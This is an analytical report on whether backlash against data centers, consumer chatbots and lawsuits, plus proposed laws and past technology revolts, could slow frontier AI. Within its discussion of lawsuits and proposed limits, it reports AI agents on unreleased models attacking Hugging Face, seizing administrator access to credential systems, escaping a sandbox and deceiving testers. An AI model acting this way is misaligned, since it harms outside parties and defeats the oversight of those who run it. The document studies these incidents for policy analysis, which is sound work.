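- Cancelled or delayed gigawatts at sites that frontier laboratories had already planned to use, such as Nexus Hubbard. A delay there would matter more than dozens of cancelled proposals without a tenant.
- A fall in construction starts and in capacity coming online across the whole country. A fall in Texas alone might only mean that building had moved.
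- Slower growth in chip sales. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales kept growing while data centers stalled, unused chips could pile up and create an overhang.
- Audited figures for how laboratories divide their compute. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a shortage has slowed capabilities research or pushed out alignment experiments.

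## Whether anger at consumer AI products reaches frontier development

Far more people use a chatbot than live near a proposed data center. Parents complain about what chatbots tell their children, and writers complain that AI companies copied their books. Lawmakers and courts have acted on several of these complaints. Whether this gives alignment researchers more time depends on which part of a laboratory's work a rule restricts:

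- Release means offering a model to the public, and includes what customers do with it.
- Training means building a model, including the data and methods a laboratory uses.
- Internal use means what a laboratory does with its own models, such as testing them or having them do AI research.

### What the current rules restrict

The table gives one example for each common complaint.

| Complaint | Law or lawsuit | What it restricts | Stage |
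|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | Lawsuits by eight US states against OpenAI | How ChatGPT treats its users, especially minors | Mostly release |
| Companion apps | California law in force since January 2026 | Chatbots that pass for human or have no plan for users who mention suicide | Release |
| Sexual deepfakes | US Take It Down Act of 2025 | Publishing the images, which websites must remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Release |
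| Low-quality generated content | Chinese rules in force since September 2025 | Posting AI-made content without a label | Release |
| Chatbots in schools | Ohio law that made school districts adopt an AI policy by July 2026 | Use by pupils and teachers | Release |
| Copied creative work | Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic | Keeping pirated books to train models | Training |

Some of these measures do little even about the original complaint. Labeling a bad video doesn't improve it, and a school district can comply with Ohio's law by adopting a policy that encourages chatbot use.

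Only the copyright case is mainly about training. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. For a laboratory that can afford to buy books, this outcome makes training data more expensive but still available. Other courts could be stricter, and an order to destroy a finished model would disrupt development much more than a payment would.

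### The argument that release rules change nothing

A laboratory can build an AI that could escape human control without selling it to anyone. If every state barred children from ChatGPT, OpenAI could still train its next model on the same chips and use that model to help build the one after that.

Bans on whole products have the same weakness. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. The blocks did not stop its developer, xAI, from training new versions.

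A release rule might even speed up research. If it drove some customers away, a laboratory could give its researchers the chips that had served those customers.

This argument holds for most of the rules in the table. It is weaker for general consumer-protection law, because governments have started using it to investigate how laboratories test unreleased models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

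The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law and can act against companies whose conduct is unfair or deceptive. Its inquiries into AI companies have moved closer to frontier development. An early demand for documents from OpenAI focused on advertising and marketing claims, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they limited harm to children from companion chatbots.

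The FTC opened a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it in September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that the demands cover security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. They followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

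Nobody outside the companies was buying those models, so the FTC's interest as a consumer regulator is probably in what the companies told the public. A company that assures customers it tests its AI safely may have deceived them if its tests are not safe. California makes this argument openly, but the FTC has not said which conduct it is examining.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models took part in the attack over about two and a half days in July. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. It seeks fines, repayment of profits,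 and a court order to stop the harm. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Consumer law can therefore apply to a laboratory's internal use of AI, but only in some circumstances. California's claims depend on the harm that agents did to outsiders and on OpenAI's public statements. A laboratory that kept its agents contained and made few public promises could automate all its research without giving a state the same grounds to sue.

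The FTC's past cases suggest how it might affect training. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Forcing a company to delete a frontier model would be far more drastic, and a court might not allow that as a remedy for misleading statements about safety. A settlement that required outside audits seems more plausible. By December 2026 the FTC had demanded evidence but apparently had not charged either company.

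### Whether the cost would slow a laboratory

A consumer backlash could slow frontier development by leaving laboratories with less money. Boycotts have done little so far. In 2025 some users deleted Duolingo, a language-learning app, after the company announced that it would be "AI-first", but its daily user count kept growing. Even a successful boycott would have hurt Duolingo, which buys AI models, and had only a small effect on the laboratories that train them.

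Fines could cost much more, depending on how courts count violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as violations, the fine would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the fine would be $2.5 billion. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a separate case, according to PPC Land (2026).

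In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over social media addiction and settling claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Meta can pay this from its very profitable advertising business. A laboratory that depends on investors would find a settlement of that size much harder to pay, but it would probably come after years of litigation.

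### Whether liability makes models safer

Lawsuits have already changed AI products. In a 2025 lawsuit, parents alleged that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said afterwards that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

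Such changes help alignment only if they improve the model itself. A company can check users' ages or block certain topics without changing what its model tends to do. But some complaints are about alignment. The eight states say chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. This behavior resembles sycophancy, one of the failures that Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to fix. A company that faced large damages for sycophancy would have a commercial reason to pay for research on it.

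A company would also have a reason to settle for a quick fix. Fortune reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens do not work as intended. A company could similarly train a model to avoid the few kinds of conversation that lead to lawsuits without removing the tendency behind them.

Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). This is weak evidence that such changes will happen, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies doing so have to list anything that might go wrong.

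### What investigations bring to light

Investigators can force companies to hand over information that they would not publish. Bonta's complaint includes the count of more than 80 incidents and describes a case in which agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. These details are more useful than most product-safety reports for judging how close AI is to escaping human control.

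But an investigator may not get much information. California says OpenAI answered the state's September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The FTC normally has to keep documents from an investigation confidential, so outsiders may learn little unless the agency sues.

The threat of a lawsuit could also make companies more secretive. Deception cases rely on a company's own statements, so lawyers may advise it to say less about safety. They may also discourage staff from writing down worries that a court could later read. Companies might give outside evaluators less access if what the evaluators learn could reach a regulator. The FTC planned to request information from one evaluator, METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

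A standing duty to report would avoid some of this, because the company could not escape it by staying silent. In October 2026 the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. If the government enforces this, it will apply to unreleased models as well as products.

### From child safety to limits on development

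Florida's case against OpenAI is the clearest example of a consumer complaint becoming a demand to restrict frontier development. In June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the design and marketing of ChatGPT. He accused them of putting speed and profit ahead of users' safety and of collecting data from minors without proper parental oversight.

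In September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails supplied by a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The first restriction would limit release, while the second would directly affect training. Florida does not appear to have obtained the order by December.

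The Hugging Face attack and news of other incidents, rather than anger about children, probably led Uthmeier to expand his demand. OpenAI disclosed the attack between the two filings. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that his request cited the attack and news that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Consumer anger had already provided an open lawsuit and a team of lawyers who knew the company.

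The eight states' lawsuits, filed in October, accuse OpenAI both of harming children and of creating rogue models that hacked other companies. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". But the states are asking for financial penalties and safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). These requests are a better guide to the lawsuits' effect on frontier development than the language of the complaints.

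Lawsuits may also lead companies to ask for industry-wide rules. The child-safety measures that Meta accepted did not bind its competitors, so it quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. OpenAI responded to Florida by saying it would work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A company that already has to meet a requirement gains if its rivals have to meet it too. It will still prefer requirements that are cheap to meet, so such requests are more likely to produce shared safety standards than a limit on training.

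There is less evidence that consumer complaints lead voters or legislators to support rules on frontier development. Chueri and Törnberg found that copyright was the leading topic in calls for restriction in parliamentary speeches about AI and work. But copyright campaigners can get what they want through licences and payments, so they have little reason to demand slower AI development.

OpenAI itself imposed the most direct limits in 2026. It announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards and "alignment improvements". In late September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety tests, as Walker reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). Legal pressure may have contributed, but the safety problems are enough to explain the limits. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so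 the interruption was probably brief.

### If laboratories withdraw from the public

A laboratory that wants to avoid more lawsuits about teenagers could sell mainly to businesses and keep its best models for its own research. Business customers are adults with contracts and legal departments, and they are less likely to win public sympathy when something goes wrong.

The public would then see less of what AI can do. Millions of users find faults that a laboratory's own tests miss, and journalists and independent researchers can examine a model only if they have access to it. Voters who used only old or restricted models might also underestimate how fast AI was improving, which would weaken support for slowing it down.

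Serious failures inside a laboratory can already go unnoticed. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If agents misbehave entirely within a company's own systems, there may be no outside victim to report it.

There is little sign so far that consumer rules are causing such a withdrawal. OpenAI responded to complaints about children by making a product for teenagers. Heavier damages could lead a laboratory to withdraw, particularly if it could earn as much from businesses. Rules that cover only consumer products would encourage this, while reporting duties that cover internal use would at least let regulators see what was happening.

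### Whether visible harms crowd out frontier rules

Legislators have limited time, and a bill to protect children is easier to explain than one about automated AI research. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 but no comparable law on frontier development. A politician who has voted for a popular child-safety law may feel they have dealt with AI.

The FTC case offers some evidence of this at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves under rules similar to their existing practices. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day. Ferguson had recently accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans so that policymakers would build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, according to Walker. An official with that view could treat enforcing existing consumer law as a substitute for new frontier rules. But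 within two weeks the task force he co-chairs had announced its reporting requirement, so he was not relying on consumer law alone.

State laws provide better evidence that work on consumer AI products can leave enough time and political support for rules on frontier models. In 2025, California adopted its companion-chatbot law and a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans within weeks of each other. New York also passed laws on both subjects that year. Both states are among the most willing to regulate technology, so they may not be typical.

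## Laws and agreements that would slow frontier AI

Campaigns against data centers and chatbots affect frontier AI only indirectly. Other measures would directly limit which models a laboratory may build or how quickly it may build better ones. Politicians, executives and researchers proposed several such measures in the second half of 2026, but by December no law in the United States or the European Union capped how capable a model could be.

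### From the July attack to proposed limits

The push for limits developed within about five months:

- In July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The same month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other laboratories made an appeal that Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) counts among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal.
- In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
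- In mid-September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).
- On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill the next day. Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards that month.
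- On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation, and OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December.

### Whether job fears or AI incidents caused the push

AI incidents and warnings from insiders explain this sequence much better than job losses do. Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He listed economic disruption as a risk of AI, but not as a reason to slow down. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,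 2026) describes the White House accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

The bill's origins are more mixed. Both sponsors were already known for warning about mass job loss, and Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists". But *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that the two called for the ban after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. Sanders talked about companies losing control of their technology, and the sponsors' summary of the bill doesn't mention jobs.

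Anger about the economy still shaped how they presented it. Their announcement opens by promising to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI*. Economic populism seems to have made some politicians ready to confront AI companies, and the incidents gave them a reason to target frontier development.

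The timing supports this. Employers had been hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed occupations for more than three years before anyone in Congress called for a ban on superintelligence. That call came about two months after the Hugging Face attack. AI was also improving unusually fast that summer, so the attack may not have been the only cause.

Executives could have commercial motives too. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. This possible motive is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't explain why its competitors agreed or why employees of several laboratories spoke up.

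Public anger may have more influence over whether these proposals become law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

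The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

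Some AI researchers and engineers support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much narrower rules, and Trump could veto it even if a later Congress passed it.

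The bill's definitions may be too broad. It also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans. Models on sale in 2026 have deceived people in tests, so a strict reading could take existing products off the market. Alignment researchers also deliberately train models to deceive, to learn how to detect and prevent it. The sponsors mention no exemption for this work in their summary.

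Casar has since moved towards a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November he called the ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would directly restrict internal use, which few of the consumer rules do.

### State and EU rules, and the attempt to override states

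The frontier AI rules in force mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's law is similar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the EU market, but a laboratory outside the EU could still use it for research.

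These laws date from 2024 and 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and they deal with catastrophic or systemic risks rather than employment. They don't slow training much, but they could make a later restriction easier to enforce, because regulators would already know who the developers are and what has gone wrong.

The Trump administration wants a federal law that would override many state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to draft one, arguing that differing state rules would hold back American companies. The order included exceptions for state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure, but none for laws on frontier safety. Such a law would keep the kinds of state rules that public anger most often produces, but could remove those that apply to frontier models. Congress could keep frontier models regulated by replacing the state rules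 with stronger federal ones.

The administration has preferred voluntary promises. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the White House accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal duties. Basu reports that it leaves room for future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself.

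### Limits that companies have proposed

Amodei suggested in November that federal legislation should have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. The last two would directly affect how much time there is for alignment work. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

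In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Pachocki had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A lower loss means a better model, so laboratories would agree not to train a model with a loss below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

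Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three problems with relying on the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- The measure misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.
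- A company could cheat at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- Companies might switch effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to how much time is left for alignment work, but they are harder to define.

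A cap on loss would catch many of the gains that come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus, a commenter he identifies with METR, who says that much of the recent speed-up seems to come from such gains.

The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Without penalties for other laboratories that break the rules, the next pause would bring the same competitive disadvantage.

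### The antitrust lawsuit

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult.

Within days, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

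The lawsuit shows that the public includes customers who want better models soon. Even if it fails, it could make company lawyers nervous about any discussion of pacing. Companies could reduce the legal risk by adopting limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would reduce it further, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

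### Talks with China

The US and China announced an AI incident hotline around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. At a second meeting in November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither the hotline nor the November agreement limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centers. The hotline suggests that incidents and security concerns, more than jobs, put AI on the agenda.

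### What a binding restriction needs

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still stop frontier development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. He describes a regime with these parts:

- A compute threshold. Governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute.
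- Tracked chips. Owners move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and governments follow new chips from the factory to make sure they go to the same places.
- Monitoring of chip use. Devices or inspectors check that nobody is using the chips for banned training.
- Limits on research. Governments restrict work that would defeat the threshold, such as more efficient training methods or ways to train one model across many small sites.
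- International verification. Each country can check that its rivals are obeying the same rules.

People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous. This would reduce the economic cost of the restrictions and the political opposition to them.

The regime targets training because it is much easier to detect than running a trained model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards.

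None of the proposals from 2026 has all these parts. The Sanders and Casar bill has a pause, an enforcement agency and a policy of seeking international agreements, but its summary defines the banned systems by their capabilities and doesn't mention chip tracking. Barnett points out that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained. The bill would also require the agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem, because developers make many copies during training and anyone with access could keep one.

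An agreement that limited both compute and how low a model's loss could go would be harder to evade than one that limited only one of them. Inspectors can check compute by counting chips, but they may not notice a better algorithm. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, though inspectors would have to trust the laboratory's measurements or get inside to repeat them.

### Whether such limits would be unworkable or harmful

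Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people in the technology industry think a mandatory American pause would be a mistake without an international agreement. Trump goes further and sees AI as a race with a single winner. Barnett partly agrees with the industry critics, because he thinks a country that slows down alone risks falling behind and that lasting restraint has to be global.

He admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today. Countries may have AI chips in secret military sites, and a country that has no hidden chips would still have to prove it. His main precedent is the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Copies of software are harder to count than nuclear weapons, but AI chips are physical objects too, and only a few factories make the best ones.

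Amodei objects to a complete pause because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay benefits such as medical treatments. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument applies more to a long halt than to limits on the speed of AI development, which he supports.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. People who worry about the same danger may therefore disagree about how to restrict AI.

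Limits on research would be intrusive too. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. That would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and a government could abuse it.

Casar replies to those who prefer voluntary rules that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. This is a persuasive argument for outside enforcement, but it doesn't show that a complete ban is the right rule.

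### How governments could lose the option

Barnett groups the ways of losing the option into four categories and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Category | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Chips spread too widely to track; new chip production becomes untraceable | People learn to fool the monitoring |
| Compute threshold | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute | Training across scattered small clusters; failure of limits on research | None |
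| Dangerous models | Development, public release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Better algorithms let people train a dangerous model with fewer chips, so governments have to track smaller clusters. This makes inspections more intrusive and countries more likely to refuse them.

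A backlash would mainly affect the last category. Barnett mentions that job displacement could offset public enthusiasm for AI and so make restrictions easier to pass. Angry voters could also weaken the companies' influence, but they can't remove researchers' knowledge of algorithms or recover a model that someone has already copied.

Displacement may also make AI politically harder to restrict. Employers who replace staff with AI come to depend on it, and Barnett expects this dependence to make restrictions more expensive. Mass job loss could therefore create many opponents of AI while making the economy harder to run without it. Barnett's regime would reduce this conflict by leaving existing models in use.

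### How late a backlash can arrive

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 of today's chips to train. People could train it with 1,000 chips after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest.

The backlash against Chinese imports took about nine years to change elections. If a backlash against AI took as long, the same training run would by then need only about five chips, even if the number needed fell at the slowest rate. No government could find every cluster of that size. Early limits on research would slow the fall in the number of chips needed.

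The deadline could come much sooner if a laboratory develops a catastrophically dangerous model first. Barnett's definition includes models that could substantially help build a directly dangerous successor. Claude may already be responsible for much of the acceleration at Anthropic, so a model that meets the definition might be close or already exist. Governments would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

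Nobody can say exactly when it becomes too late for laws or agreements to slow frontier AI. Barnett finds no clear points of no return and suspects that people may recognise one only after passing it. A backlash that began in 2027 could still produce a workable compute threshold if dangerous models remained expensive to train. A backlash that began only after mass unemployment in the 2030s would probably be too late, unless AI progress had slowed a great deal.

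Governments could gain more time for alignment work by preparing to restrict AI before the public demands it. Barnett recommends putting tamper-resistant location trackers in new AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated among a few suppliers, developing ways to monitor chip use, and requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. These steps wouldn't halt AI development, so they need much less political support than a ban. If the public later demanded restrictions, governments could enforce them without first spending years building a system to do so.

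## What earlier technologies show about backlash

Nobody knows how much a popular revolt would slow frontier AI, but people have resisted new technologies for centuries. They have often limited a technology's use in particular places, but have much less often stopped anyone from developing it. Some of these delays lasted months, and others have continued for decades.

To compare these cases with AI, we need to know what people feared and whether they stopped research, production or use. We also need to know how long the delay lasted and where the activity moved.

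### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mainly in 1811 and 1812. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) describes three regional movements with different aims. In Nottinghamshire, stocking-makers objected to falling pay and to wide frames, which let less skilled workers make cheap stockings. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked the shearing frames that did their work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

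The Luddites had broken more than 800 frames by 1812, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame-breaking*. The government sent 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In March 1811, Nottingham employers had agreed to recommend a return to the old rates of pay, but the agreement broke down before winter.

In Yorkshire, opposition did not stop the spread of machines. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, describes a February 1817 petition in which cloth workers said that the county's gig mills (machines that raise the surface of cloth) had increased from five in 1806 to 72 by 1817. Machine-worked shears had increased from about 100 to 1,462 over the same period. Of the 3,378 workers in the petition's latest count, only 763 had full employment.

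Some earlier attacks had been more effective. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, reports that after riots in Wiltshire in 1802, most mill owners there did not adopt gig mills or shearing frames for several years. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies, which spin several threads at once, out of widespread use until the late 1780s. Workers in Lancashire burned the first jennies but soon accepted them because the growing cotton industry hired people who had lost work.

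The Swing riots of 1830 are the best-measured case. Farm workers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Swing". Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes, using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and surveys of farming to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without them.

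This difference doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the true effect larger than it looks. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how angry their workers were. These parishes had about as much unrest as others before 1830, but much less in the Swing years.

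From this, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots in a parish, whereas a simple comparison gives less than 0.4. Part of the gap exists because their records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. The finding that machines caused riots is therefore much more certain than the number of riots they caused.

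The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where workers could more easily find other jobs. The riots also came long after the threshing machine, which a Scottish engineer invented in 1786 and farmers adopted faster after 1810. Griffin notes that the major waves of machine-breaking, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, coincided with financial crises or depressions. This supports the idea that a backlash over AI and jobs might stay weak until a recession.

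The army put down the Swing riots, and courts transported 505 people to a penal colony. But the rioters partly succeeded. Farmers who replaced their machines risked arson, and in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the early 1840s.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power had begun to decline before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, though people often blame the accident for ending its growth. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* points out that orders for new reactors had almost stopped by then. The last came in 1978, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

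Money was a large part of the reason utilities deferred and cancelled nuclear plants. In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of all their nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* counts more than 120 cancelled orders and attributes them to rising costs, construction times of over a decade, weak demand, and public fear after nuclear accidents.

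Public opposition helped hold back nuclear power, mostly by making reactors more expensive. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger. It says safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold, and that public outcry was a large part of the reason for the rules. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, but after about 1970 regulation and protest led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less and costs stayed high.

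Opponents sometimes stopped a nuclear plant directly. Wisconsin regulators refused to certify the Tyrone 2 reactor in 1974 because the public opposed it and electricity demand was growing too slowly, according to Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects*. Because both causes contributed, nobody can say how many years of the delay were due to opposition alone.

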